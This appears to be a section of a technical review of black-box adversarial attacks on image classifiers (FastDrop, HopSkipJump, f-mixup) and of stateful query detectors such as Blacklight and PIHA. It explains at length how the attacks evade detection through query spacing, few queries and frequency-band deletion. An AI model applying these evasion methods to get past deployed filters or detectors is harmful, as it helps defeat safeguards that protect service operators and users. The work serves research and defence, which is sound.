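| HopSkipJump | Labels | 6–7 | 96.4–98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 19–48 | 61.6–94.9% |

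Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. When the operator rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within the limit. This is weak evidence for the slower attacks, because many of them failed even without Blacklight. In the larger tests that the researchers published in 2022, label-only NES succeeded on only 1% of digits without a defence. The result for HopSkipJump is more convincing, since it succeeded on 99% of ImageNet pictures in those tests without Blacklight.

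Coverage was lowest for the Boundary Attack, whose early queries can be further apart because it approaches the original slowly. But even with a million queries per picture, the attack never succeeded when the operator rejected flagged queries.

Li, Shan and colleagues also ran the five attacks against Stateful Detection on CIFAR-10. It flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of the queries, and attackers who switched accounts after each ban succeeded on 78% to 100% of pictures. It flagged so few because it needs 50 past queries and clears its history after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 2%. On the same dataset, Blacklight flagged 68.8% of the queries from the Boundary Attack and at least 96.4% from each of the others.

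The 2022 tests added three attacks, including QEBA, which can restrict its search to smooth patterns. Li, Shan and colleagues found coverage of 96.9% to 99.5% for QEBA, about the same as for HopSkipJump. Smooth noise can get past JPEG compression but does not hide an attack from Blacklight, which depends on how many values cross a cutoff and where they are. QEBA's test shifts are as faint as HopSkipJump's, so few values cross the cutoff.

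False alarms were rare in these tests. With the threshold at 25 matches, Blacklight flagged less than 0.1% of harmless pictures on each of the four datasets. The rate was 0.37% for a million ImageNet training pictures sent without emptying the store. For Flickr photographs that shared a keyword, with exact duplicates removed, it ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Video frames are a harder case because they resemble one another much more.

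### Attackers who know about Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector, Blacklight. They added noise to each query, or shifted, rotated or enlarged it, and ran 20 attacks per setting on CIFAR-10. When flagged queries were not rejected, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 95% with the faintest noise (σ = 0.0001) to 5% with σ = 0.005. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 85% of the time at the higher noise level. Blacklight detected every successful attack.

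However, they report only the detection rate for these tests, not the coverage, which could have been low. Feng and colleagues later confirmed that query blinding left attackers with a success rate of 0% against Blacklight, although their own evasion method did much better.

Random shifts may have failed partly because so few are possible. A shift of up to 10% moves a CIFAR-10 picture by at most three pixels in each direction. If the shifts are whole pixels, there are only 49 possible positions, so at least two of any 50 queries share a position. Shifts would otherwise be a problem for the published version of Blacklight, because its pixel salt depends on position, so moving a detail changes its hashes. The earlier version had no such salt, and a shift would have left most windows unchanged.

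Blacklight still detected every attack when Li, Shan and colleagues increased the step size of NES more than a thousandfold and that of HopSkipJump up to a millionfold. The larger steps also stopped NES from working altogether and reduced HopSkipJump's success rate to 15%.

Their strongest attacker knew the window length and rounding step and chose the smallest set of pixel changes that would alter every window. In the first version of the study, the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation limit after 23 queries if no hashes could match, and after 533 if up to 25 could. Li, Shan and colleagues later repeated the test with salted pixel values. The altered queries got past the detector, but the attack never succeeded, even after 100,000 queries, because the changes needed to hide a query were so large that its label gave little information about the boundary near the original picture.

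An attacker who worked out the settings from rejected queries succeeded on 5% to 25% of images in the three colour datasets when the pixel salt was switched off, and on none when it was on.

A patient attacker can also wait for the operator to empty the store. With this approach, HopSkipJump needed 1,092 resets to finish on CIFAR-10, which would take about three years at one reset a day. It sent about 1,120 queries, so the attacker got roughly one useful answer per day. An attacker could work on many unrelated pictures in parallel, since their fingerprints would not match one another.

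### Short attacks and larger perturbations

All these tests depend on attacks sending many similar queries. To test Blacklight against more efficient attacks, Li, Shan and colleagues took evenly spaced queries from the attacks they had already recorded. The table gives the share of these shortened attacks that Blacklight detected on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 100 queries | 50 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
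| NES, probabilities | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| NES, labels | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| ECO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 90% | 89% | 48% |

They attribute the low figures for label-only NES and the Boundary Attack to how both attacks move between the original image and one from the target class. Ten queries from such a search may be too far apart to match.

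These shortened sequences keep only ten queries from searches that needed hundreds or thousands of labels, so they are not real attacks. An attack designed to use so few queries would send different ones. The high detection rates for HopSkipJump and ECO are therefore weak evidence of how well Blacklight would detect FastDrop, which removes whole frequency bands, whereas the older attacks make many tiny adjustments.

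A second test used white-box attacks to simulate a query-based attack that could estimate gradients perfectly, counting each step as one query. Blacklight detected all the attacks based on Carlini and Wagner's method, which averaged 6.3 queries, but only 81% of those based on projected gradient descent, which averaged 3.1. Projected gradient descent repeatedly steps along the gradient while keeping the total change to the image within a fixed limit.

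Attackers who accept larger perturbations can also stop earlier, before their queries cluster near the original image. Blacklight detected every attack on CIFAR-10 when the perturbation's root mean square was limited to 0.10. At a limit of 0.15, it detected 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HopSkipJump attacks, and at 0.20 it detected only 40% of each. It detected all the NES and ECO attacks at both higher limits.

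The operator can respond by requiring fewer matches. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 raised the detection rate for the Boundary Attack to 100% at the 0.15 limit and 95% at 0.20. The detection rate for HopSkipJump remained at 40% at the 0.20 limit. The false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%.

How much this weakness matters depends on whether a person looks at the picture. A root mean square change of 0.15 amounts to 38 brightness levels per value, which is easy to see. Li, Shan and colleagues note that a change of 0.20 is larger than the distance between some pairs of harmless pictures. An attacker who only has to fool an automatic system might not care that the change is visible.

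Neither Blacklight nor Stateful Detection can stop an attacker who prepares the picture on a substitute model and submits it once. Both research teams suggest combining their detectors with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other networks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that this training cut the success rate of one untargeted transfer attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on harmless pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

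### PIHA

Blacklight's hashes change completely when a single rounded value in a window changes. *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) instead uses a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks the same. Like Blacklight, PIHA compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects it if its hash is too close to a stored one.

According to Feng and colleagues, PIHA first removes high frequencies from the picture with a low-pass filter. It then converts the picture to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, divides it into blocks and computes local binary patterns. These patterns record whether each pixel is darker or brighter than its neighbours, but not by how much.

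Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, with 101 to its left and 99 to its right. The pattern records "brighter" on the left and "darker" on the right. Adding 20 to all three values leaves the pattern unchanged but could change many of Blacklight's rounded values. Before making the comparison, PIHA applies a low-pass filter, which largely averages out fine grain that alternates between +5 and −5.

A smooth change can have more effect. If the attacker adds 0, 2 and 4 to the three pixels from left to right, they become 101, 102 and 103, and both comparisons reverse. This happens most easily in flat areas such as sky, where neighbouring values are almost equal. The same change would not reverse the comparisons around a strong edge.

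An attacker therefore gains little by adding fine noise to make queries look unrelated. PIHA filters out most of the noise, so queries that differ only in fine detail should have nearly the same hash. To change the hash, the attacker has to alter the image's coarse structure. Liu and colleagues found in frequency tests that classifiers are usually most sensitive to such changes, so they are more likely to change the label and mislead the attacker's search.

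The filter may also make harmless pictures harder to tell apart. Two photographs of the same scene can differ mainly in fine detail, and a perceptual hash is designed to match such pictures. When Li, Shan and colleagues tested a different perceptual hash, dhash, as an attack detector, it wrongly flagged more than 10% of their Flickr photographs. PIHA's false-positive rate could be quite different, since it depends on the filter and the matching threshold.

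## FastDrop, which removes frequency bands in about 13 queries

Blacklight and PIHA can only catch an attacker who submits near-copies of the same picture. *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* (Mou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents FastDrop, an attack that submits very few pictures and makes large changes between them. It deletes more and more detail from the original picture until the label changes, without following the decision boundary or estimating a direction across it.

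### Deleting waves and restoring some of them

The attacker applies the Fourier transform, which splits the picture into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the amplitudes form a grid of the same size. The attacker cuts this grid into 112 square frames, one inside another, and ranks them by average amplitude. They set the weakest frames to zero, convert the result back into pixels and submit it to the classifier. If the label is still right, they zero the next weakest frames and try again. At first they zero several frames at a time, because the weakest ones contain so little of the picture.

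The frames are only roughly frequency bands. Mou and colleagues place the low frequencies around the outside of the grid, so the outermost frame contains both broad shapes and fine stripes that run exactly horizontally or vertically. The innermost frames contain only waves that are fine in both directions, such as diagonal texture, and the attacker usually deletes these first.

Once the label is wrong, the attacker tries to make the change smaller. They restore the deleted frames one at a time, starting with the last one. If the label is still wrong, they leave the frame in. Otherwise, they delete it again. Then they make a second pass. To save queries, they do this only when the deletions have changed the picture by more than a preset amount.

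Suppose the picture is the four-pixel row 7, 3, 3, 3, which has one slow wave and one fast wave. Deleting the fast wave leaves 6, 4, 2, 4. If the label is still right, the attacker also deletes the slow wave, which leaves 4, 4, 4, 4. If that changes the label, the attacker can try restoring the fast wave, which gives 5, 3, 5, 3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker can keep this smaller change, which has an l2 size of 2.83 instead of 3.46.

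The squared sizes of the deleted waves simply add up. For one colour channel with N pixels,

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\in D}|X_k|^2 ,$$

where D is the set of deleted waves and |X_k| is the amplitude of wave k as the transform computes it. Restoring a frame therefore always reduces the perturbation, and the attacker can calculate by how much without sending a query.

The order of deletion greatly affects the attack. In tests on ResNet-50, Mou and colleagues got almost the same result when they ordered the frames by position, from fine to coarse, as when they ranked them by amplitude. When they deleted the strongest frames first, the average number of queries rose from 13.7 to 63.4 and the median perturbation from 14.9 to 164.6. A perturbation of 164.6 amounts to 108 brightness levels per value and leaves little of the picture.

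Mou and colleagues chose the Fourier transform over the cosine transform because it separates amplitude from phase, which carries much of a picture's structure and which the attacker leaves unchanged. But a wave with zero amplitude is gone whatever its phase, so this advantage is doubtful when the attacker deletes waves completely. It would matter more if the attacker only weakened them. They tried this too, by multiplying the amplitudes by random fractions, but it worked less well, taking about 114 queries and succeeding on only 68.5% of pictures.

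### Why deletion takes fewer queries than adding noise

A HopSkipJump attacker has to find a useful direction among 150,528 dimensions, using only one label per query. FastDrop sets the direction in advance, by removing the image's own fine detail, so the attacker needs the labels only to decide how much to remove. The search also ends after at most 112 frames, when nothing is left to delete, whereas an attacker who adds random noise can keep drawing new samples indefinitely.

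Mou and colleagues justify this direction by citing earlier evidence that high frequencies contribute to classifiers' accuracy. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that noise of a given size does more damage at low frequencies. High-frequency components of photographs are weak, so an attacker can delete many of them with the same l2 change as deleting a few low-frequency ones.

The disadvantage is that this path rarely leads to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and using more queries doesn't improve the result much. When Mou and colleagues added a binary search between the original and the finished picture, it took nine more queries and reduced the l2 size of the change only from 15.0 to 13.4.

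### Query counts at the same perturbation size

Mou and colleagues compared FastDrop with three other label-only attacks: HopSkipJump, GeoDA and BOA, which uses Bayesian optimisation to search a small set of directions. They adjusted HopSkipJump and GeoDA to reach about the same median perturbation with as few queries as possible. The table gives the results for 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

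| Attack | Success rate | Median l2 size | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDrop | 100% | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| GeoDA, smooth patterns only | 100% | 15.0 | 453.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 15.1 | 1,245.0 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 100% | 15.3 | 1,817.7 |
| BOA, at most 100 queries | 59.6% | 20.0 | 66.4 |
| BOA, at most 1,000 queries | 67.4% | 20.0 | 359.8 |

FastDrop needed 33 times fewer queries than the next best attack that always succeeded. The figure of 1,818 queries for GeoDA with all directions looks too high, since Rahmati and colleagues got the median perturbation below 12 after 1,000 queries on the same type of network. The HopSkipJump result agrees better with their measurements.

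FastDrop averaged between 12.6 and 20.6 queries on five other networks, including ones trained on Flowers-102 (photographs of flowers) and STL-10 (everyday objects in ten classes). Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it took 16.0 queries to GeoDA's 87.2 and failed on 2.5% of pictures. Mou and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants to succeed every time on such small pictures should use another attack.

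The success rates in the table are not directly comparable, because BOA failed if it could not stay within an l2 limit of 20, while FastDrop had no limit. FastDrop's median l2 distance was 15.0 and its mean was 16.9, so with a limit of 15 it would have failed on about half the images.

A change of 15, spread evenly, shifts each of the image's 150,528 values by about 10 brightness levels. It is also large compared with the changes other attacks make on ResNet-50. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reports a median below 3.0 after fewer than 30,000 queries. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), label-only attacks reached averages of 3.1 to 7.0 with 71,000 to 261,000 queries, and Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.9. FastDrop needs the fewest queries to reach a fairly large perturbation, but offers little to an attacker who needs a small one.

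The l2 size of the change may overstate how visible it is, since losing fine detail looks like a slight blur. Mou and colleagues show examples that look similar to the originals, but they did not test whether people notice the difference. They list making the changes less visible as future work.

FastDrop also worked against two commercial image-labelling services, succeeding on at least 99.9% of the ImageNet pictures tested. It took 5.1 queries on average against Baidu's service and 18.5 against Tencent's. HopSkipJump needed 77 times as many queries for the same perturbation size, and took about six minutes per picture, compared with seven seconds for FastDrop. A new top label isn't always a serious mistake, because a general labelling service can describe one photograph in several correct ways. The median perturbation on Baidu's service was only 8.6, which suggests that its top label changes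 easily.

### Results against Blacklight

Mou and colleagues then ran the same attacks with Blacklight monitoring the queries. The table shows the share of attacks that Blacklight detected before they finished.

| Dataset and network | HopSkipJump | GeoDA, smooth patterns | BOA | FastDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 50.8% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 100% | 99.9% | 51.5% | 4.2% |
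| Flowers-102, ResNet-34 | 100% | 99.9% | 62.8% | 1.6% |
| Flowers-102, VGG-19 | 100% | 99.8% | 50.4% | 1.9% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 100% | 48.6% | 15.3% |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 99.5% | 100% | 40.2% | 14.9% |

Mou and colleagues do not explain why Blacklight caught so many more FastDrop attacks on STL-10, but their other tests suggest that the restoring phase is the reason. They ran FastDrop without that phase on three of these networks, so we can work out how often the attacker needed it and how many queries it added.

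| | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Flowers-102, ResNet-34 | STL-10, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fail with deletion alone | 1.6% | 1.2% | 14.2% |
| Queries added by restoring, on average | 2.8 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Attacks that Blacklight detects | 4.0% | 1.6% | 14.9% |

The values in all three rows rise and fall together. Three cases are weak evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. During deletion, the attacker can remove several weak frames at once to keep successive pictures dissimilar. During restoration, the attacker tests one frame at a time, and a single weak frame hardly changes the picture. Restoring the last deleted frame may reproduce an earlier query exactly. If this explanation is right, Blacklight misses nearly every attack that needs only deletion and catches most of the rest.

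STL-10 pictures probably need restoring more often because the dataset has only ten classes. The classifier gives even a blank picture some label, and about a tenth of the pictures belong to that class. Deleting everything from one of those pictures may never change its label, while a partly restored version can get a different one.

### Why the fingerprints do not match

On ImageNet, Blacklight rounds pixel values to steps of 50 brightness levels and hashes runs of 50 values. It flags a query if more than half of its 50 hashes match those of an earlier query.

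Assume that the deletions change the values by a root mean square of 10 levels, following a bell curve, and that the original values lie evenly between the rounding cutoffs. The average change is then 8 levels, so about 16% of the values cross a cutoff. A run of 50 values survives only if none of them does, which has a probability of

$$(1-0.16)^{50}\approx 0.00016 .$$

On these assumptions, the original and the finished picture have almost no hashes in common.

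But Blacklight compares each query with all the earlier ones, and successive queries are closer together than the first and the last. If the attacker reaches a change of 15 in 11 equal steps, the squares of the step sizes add up to the square of the total, so each step has an l2 size of 15/√11, or about 4.5, which is a root mean square of 3 levels per value. About 5% of the values cross a cutoff, and a run of 50 values stays unchanged about 9% of the time. Roughly 4 of the 50 hashes should match, far below the 26 Blacklight needs.

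Two pictures would have to be within an l2 distance of about 1.3 for the expected number of matches to reach 25. HopSkipJump's queries easily come that close because they are slightly shifted copies of one boundary picture. FastDrop's optional final binary search would also produce pictures that close, since each step halves the distance. After four steps, successive pictures would be less than 1 apart. An attacker who used the search would get a slightly smaller perturbation but would probably no longer evade the defence.

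The estimate assumes that the change is spread evenly, but in a real photograph it is not. Deleting fine waves changes edges and textures a lot but barely changes clear sky or a plain wall. If such areas cover more than half of the picture, most of the runs may stay the same. This could explain some of the attacks that Blacklight caught.

Measurements with random noise support the rough size of these numbers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, added noise to 100 pictures and measured how often Blacklight matched the noisy copies to the originals. On ImageNet, detection worsened once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01, or an l2 size of 3.9. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, noise with a standard deviation of about 5 brightness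 levels was enough to get queries past Blacklight on ImageNet. FastDrop's average step lies between these two values, and its total change is about twice the larger one.

### Few queries or large differences

FastDrop makes fewer queries than HopSkipJump, and the distances between its queries are also different. Either difference could explain the low detection rates. Fourteen queries form 91 pairs that Blacklight could match, while 1,245 queries form about 774,000. If each pair of FastDrop queries had the same independent chance of matching, a detection rate of 4% would imply a chance of about 1 in 2,200 per pair. An attack that made 1,245 queries with the same distances between them would then produce around 350 matches, and Blacklight would almost certainly detect it.

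Using few queries is not enough on its own to evade Blacklight. When Li, Shan and colleagues kept only ten queries from each HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10, Blacklight still detected 91% of the attacks. Complete BOA attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 66 queries even with the lower limit, nearly five times as many as FastDrop, yet about half went undetected. Raising the limit to 1,000 queries did not change the detection rate. The distance between queries must therefore matter a good deal.

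The distances are large only by Blacklight's standards, and a person looking at the queries would see one photograph getting blurrier. Two unrelated pictures with independent pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would be about 158 apart, ten times the distance between FastDrop's first and last pictures.

A result by Hooda and colleagues helps to show how much room this leaves the defender. They consider any detector that converts pictures into features and flags a query whose features lie within some distance of an earlier query's. They assume that the distance between two pictures' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between their pixels. For pictures with many dimensions d, their limit amounts to saying that the detector can reliably catch noise with standard deviation β only if, roughly,

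$$\beta\sqrt d\;\le\;\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha},$$

where M is the average distance between harmless pictures and α is the false positive rate. The left side is the typical l2 size of the noise. To catch larger noise, the defender must accept matches at a greater distance, and at some point harmless pictures begin to match too.

With a detector that measures pixel distance directly, K_U equals K_L, and the right side is at least M. FastDrop's perturbation of 15 is far below 158, so this limit does not prevent such a detector from recognising its queries. The limit doesn't guarantee that the detector will succeed either, because some harmless pictures, such as successive video frames, are much closer together than average. Blacklight misses FastDrop because it looks for exact matches between short runs of rounded values, and such matches are a poor substitute for distance when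 many values change moderately. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes the general weakness, which is that two pictures can be close by the measure a detector is meant to approximate and still differ under its fast approximation.

### Rounding, filtering and pixel deflection

Mou and colleagues also tested the attacks on ResNet-50 with four stateless defences besides JPEG compression. One of them, TWIS (Hu and colleagues, 2019), tests how easily small further changes alter an image's label, because natural and tampered images tend to respond differently. The table gives the attack success rates.

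| Attack | None | Pixel deflection | TWIS | 3×3 median filter | 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastDrop | 100% | 44.8% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 15.2% | 89.5% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| GeoDA, smooth patterns | 100% | 47.4% | 89.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GeoDA, all directions | 100% | 18.7% | 85.5% | 98.3% | 100% |
| BOA | 67.4% | 67.7% | 83.7% | 65.9% | 64.1% |

Rounding had almost no effect on FastDrop. The median filter stopped it on only a tenth of pictures, though that was more often than it stopped HopSkipJump or GeoDA. Neither defence can restore the detail that FastDrop deletes. But FastDrop stops deleting as soon as the label changes, so the picture may lie just across the decision boundary, where either defence can disturb it enough to change the label back.

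Pixel deflection was the only one of these defences that stopped most FastDrop attacks. FastDrop succeeded against it three times as often as HopSkipJump, but slightly less often than GeoDA with smooth patterns and much less often than BOA. The two versions of GeoDA give the clearest evidence about the effect of frequency, because they differ only in which directions they search. Restricting the search to smooth patterns raised the success rate from 18.7% to 47.4%. Pixel deflection replaces pixels with nearby ones, which changes a smooth perturbation very little because neighbouring pixels are shifted by almost the same amount.

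BOA's success rate rises from 67.4% to 83.7% under TWIS, which is odd because a defence should not make an attack more successful. TWIS is a detector, so the TWIS column may give the share of successful adversarial images that it failed to flag, while the first column gives the share of all attacks that succeeded. Mou and colleagues do not say whether it does. If it does, BOA's overall success rate with TWIS in place would be about 56%, and FastDrop's would still be 96.7%.

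With JPEG compression, HopSkipJump and GeoDA succeeded more often as the quality setting fell. Mou and colleagues explain that heavy compression damages the picture further instead of recovering the right label. FastDrop's success rate rose as the quality moved away from 40 in either direction. The rise at higher quality fits how FastDrop works. The attack has already deleted much of the picture's fine detail, so mild compression removes little more and leaves the picture almost as the attacker made it.

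These figures are all hard to interpret because Mou and colleagues do not say whether the attacker queried the classifier through the stateless defences or whether they applied the defences to finished images. HopSkipJump's near-perfect success against rounding and the median filter suggests that the attacker searched with the defence in place, since both methods reduced its success when Juraev and colleagues applied them to finished images. The JPEG results suggest the opposite, because if the attacker had searched through the compression step, mild compression should not have hindered HopSkipJump more than heavy compression did.

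If the defences were tested on finished adversarial images, the results show that filters rarely undo FastDrop's changes, but a real attacker could succeed more often by continuing to delete detail until the defended classifier made a mistake. If the attack was run against the defended classifier, the success rates are more realistic, but the query counts are missing. A defence that raised FastDrop's query count from 14 to 100 would give a detector many more chances to catch the attack, even if the attack still succeeded.

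None of these defences is designed to restore the missing detail. A diffusion model might restore it, but Amerehi and Healy tested theirs only on perturbations much fainter than FastDrop's.

### Adversarial training

To test adversarial training, Mou and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. FastDrop succeeded on every picture, but it took 43.4 queries, about three times as many as usual, and the l2 size rose from 15.0 to 25.1, which is between 16 and 17 brightness levels per value. This is probably because a network trained this way relies less on faint detail, so the attacker has to delete stronger and coarser waves before the label changes.

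HopSkipJump needed 3,216 queries on the same network and still produced a larger perturbation, at 30.8. GeoDA's perturbations had barely shrunk after 3,000 queries, and BOA succeeded on only 23.6% of pictures.

Mou and colleagues report 100% success rates here for HopSkipJump, GeoDA and FastDrop, but they set no limit on the size of the change, so these rates are little evidence of how well the defence works. Adversarial training made FastDrop's change two-thirds larger, which could make an otherwise unnoticeable change look like obvious blurring. It also tripled the number of queries, to 43. They did not run Blacklight on this network, so we don't know whether 43 queries would have been enough for Blacklight to detect the attack.

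### Untargeted attacks only

All of FastDrop's results are for untargeted attacks, which are easier because any wrong label will do. Mou and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. The method doesn't obviously extend to them, because an attacker normally has to add something to a picture to reach a chosen class, and FastDrop only removes detail. If it removes detail from a photograph of a tiger cat, the classifier may mistake the coarser image for another animal, but there is no reason to expect it to see a bus.

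This limits who could use the attack. Any wrong label may be enough to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter, but unlocking another person's phone requires the classifier to mistake the attacker for that person.

### PIHA and later detectors

No independent group appears to have repeated the FastDrop experiments, and there seems to be no published test of it against PIHA. Hooda and colleagues describe PIHA in enough detail to suggest what might happen. After applying its low-pass filter, PIHA keeps only hue, the position of each colour on the colour wheel. It then adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and compares neighbouring sums.

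Within such a block, waves that repeat more often than every 7 pixels largely cancel out. In a 224-pixel picture, these waves have more than 32 cycles across the picture, and FastDrop usually deletes them first. If hue behaved like brightness, successive queries would have nearly the same sums, and PIHA would probably recognise them.

But hue can change abruptly. A nearly grey pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 101 and 100 is faintly green, while one with 101, 100 and 100 is faintly red. Deleting fine detail could therefore scramble the hues in grey areas but not in strongly coloured ones. In the noise tests by Hooda and colleagues, PIHA detected more noisy copies than Blacklight on ImageNet, but it also did worse when the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. Random noise differs from deletion, so these results don't show how well PIHA handles deleted detail.

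FastDrop may finish before detectors that wait for a pattern to build up can catch it. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* needs at least 15 similar queries before it makes its final check, more than the 13.7 that FastDrop averaged on ResNet-50. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* gives figures for three other recent detectors. QPA first flagged one score-based attack on ImageNet after an average of 17.8 queries, and GWAD works best with a record of 256 queries. AdvQDet needs only about three, because it uses a trained image encoder to compare each new picture directly with the stored ones. It is the only one of these detectors fast enough to stop a typical FastDrop attack, provided that its encoder treats a photograph and a blurred copy as the same picture.

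## Frequency mixing, and detection of queries close to the decision boundary

Frequency mixing, or f-mixup, replaces a band of a picture's middle or high frequencies with the same band from another picture, whereas FastDrop only removes detail. Li, Zhang and colleagues presented it in *F-mixup* (2021) as an attack that needs only labels. They extended it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attack with Frequency Mixup* (2022), which also proposes boundary detection, a way to catch attackers by how often their queries fall close to the decision boundary.

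### Swapping a band of frequencies

The attacker takes the original picture $x_i$ and a second picture $x_j$, both M pixels wide and high, and computes

$$\tilde x_i=\mathrm{bsf}(x_i;\,r_l,r_h)+\mathrm{bpf}(x_j;\,r_l,r_h).$$

The band-stop filter, bsf, removes all frequencies between the cutoffs $r_l$ and $r_h$, and the band-pass filter, bpf, keeps only those frequencies. The sum of their outputs, $\tilde x_i$, is the mixed image that the attacker submits.

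The cutoffs are circles on the grid of waves, with the slowest waves at the centre. If the circles have radii $R_l$ and $R_h$, then

$$r_l=\frac{2R_l}{M},\qquad r_h=\frac{2R_h}{M}.$$

A cutoff of 1 corresponds to a wave that repeats every two pixels, and a cutoff of 0.5 to one that repeats every four. Waves on the same circle have the same wavelength, whatever their direction, so f-mixup's circular cutoff separates coarse from fine detail more cleanly than FastDrop's square frames do.

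The fast wave in the four-pixel row 7, 3, 3, 3 is (+1, −1, +1, −1). A second row, 3, 5, 3, 5, has the same average, no slow wave and the fast wave (−1, +1, −1, +1). Replacing the first row's fast wave with the second's produces 5, 5, 1, 5, which keeps the first row's slow wave but has the second row's fine detail.

This swap has an l2 size of 4, while deleting the fast wave would change the row by only 2. The gap is unusually large here because the two fast waves are exact opposites. Bands from unrelated photographs are closer to perpendicular, so the squared size of a swap is roughly the sum of the two bands' squared sizes. If both bands are equally strong, a swap changes the picture about 1.4 times as much as a deletion. However, swapping gives the attacker more options, since every other photograph supplies a different band to try.

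Li, Zhang and colleagues swap the higher frequency bands because these are weak in most photographs and hard for people to see, but convolutional networks, the type used in most of these tests, can use them to make predictions. They also found that deeper networks tend to rely more on high frequencies, and suggest this may explain why accuracy and robustness conflict.

This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that random noise does more damage at low frequencies, because a swapped band has structure that random noise lacks. Its waves line up to form the edges and textures of a real object, which a network trained on photographs has learned to recognise.

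In their 2021 experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16, a common network, on CIFAR-10. They compared f-mixup's success rates at different l2 perturbation sizes with those of several other methods, including SimBA and ordinary mixup, which blends two whole pictures, and they report large advantages for f-mixup. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a wave that repeats every four pixels may outline an animal's ear. In a 224-pixel photograph, the same wave would be closer to the texture of its fur. The argument that people overlook these frequencies is therefore weaker for CIFAR-10.

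### f-attack and frequency binary search

f-attack, the attack in the 2022 paper, builds on f-mixup. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed it to succeed within hundreds of queries and to evade detection. They acknowledge that existing attacks do better when the attacker can send thousands of queries and no detector is in use.

That limit makes sense, because swapping a band, like deleting one, rarely leads to the nearest point on the decision boundary. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024), a related attack, shows the same pattern. It replaced the original picture's high frequencies with those of a fractal, a pattern generated by a mathematical formula, and lowered the cutoff until the label changed. It then continued with an evolutionary search. The table gives the average l2 size of the perturbations on 50 pictures for this starting point and for the same search started from random noise.

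| Network | Noise, 2,000 queries | Mixed, 2,000 queries | Noise, 30,000 queries | Mixed, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.30 | 15.67 | 3.09 | 3.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.88 | 17.77 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.54 | 12.15 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| ViT | 28.98 | 19.78 | 3.08 | 3.17 |

Mixing made the perturbation 23% to 44% smaller after 2,000 queries, but the advantage had disappeared by 30,000. Tajima and Ono also tried mixing in the fractal partway through the search. In a preliminary test on eight pictures, the average perturbation was between 6 and 8 when they mixed it in after 1,000 queries, and between 10 and 12 when they did so after 10,000. Mixing late probably undoes much of the search's progress.

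The 2022 paper also presents frequency binary search as an add-on for other attacks. In an ordinary binary search, an equal blend of two pictures contains every wave of both at half strength. The frequency version is based on f-mixup and instead adjusts how much of the spectrum comes from each picture. With 112 possible cutoffs, repeated halving takes about seven queries. The result can keep the original's coarse waves at full strength and take only finer ones from the other picture. According to Tajima and Ono, this search reaches a very different region from an ordinary binary search.

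The add-on changes only one part of the attack, so a HopSkipJump attacker who uses it still has to submit a batch of about 100 near-copies to estimate a direction at the boundary.

### Boundary detection

Even a service that returns only labels computes a probability for every class, and the operator can see these probabilities. Boundary detection uses the highest two, $p_1$ and $p_2$, which are nearly equal when a picture is close to the decision boundary. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang describe it as flagging accounts that send many such queries. One way to write the rule for an account with queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

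$$\#\{k : p_1(x_k)-p_2(x_k)<\delta\}>c ,$$

where # counts the queries that meet the condition, δ is the gap below which a query counts as a near tie, and c is the number of near ties that the operator tolerates.

A query with probabilities of 0.93 for "tiger cat" and 0.03 for "lynx" has a gap of 0.90 and raises no suspicion. If the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.46, the gap is only 0.02, so the query is close to the decision boundary. One such query is weak evidence of an attack, since some ordinary photographs are ambiguous, but an attacker who follows the boundary sends them constantly.

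Zimmer and colleagues assume that a class's probability follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the original picture and the mislabelled one, which gives a rough idea of how often an attack's queries produce near ties. If most of the rise takes place over a tenth of the line and only two classes matter, the gap between their probabilities is below 0.1 only within about 0.5% of the line's length on either side of the boundary. A ten-step binary search is certain to be inside this strip from the eighth query onwards. Nearly all the pictures in the HopSkipJump batch that follows should also be near ties.

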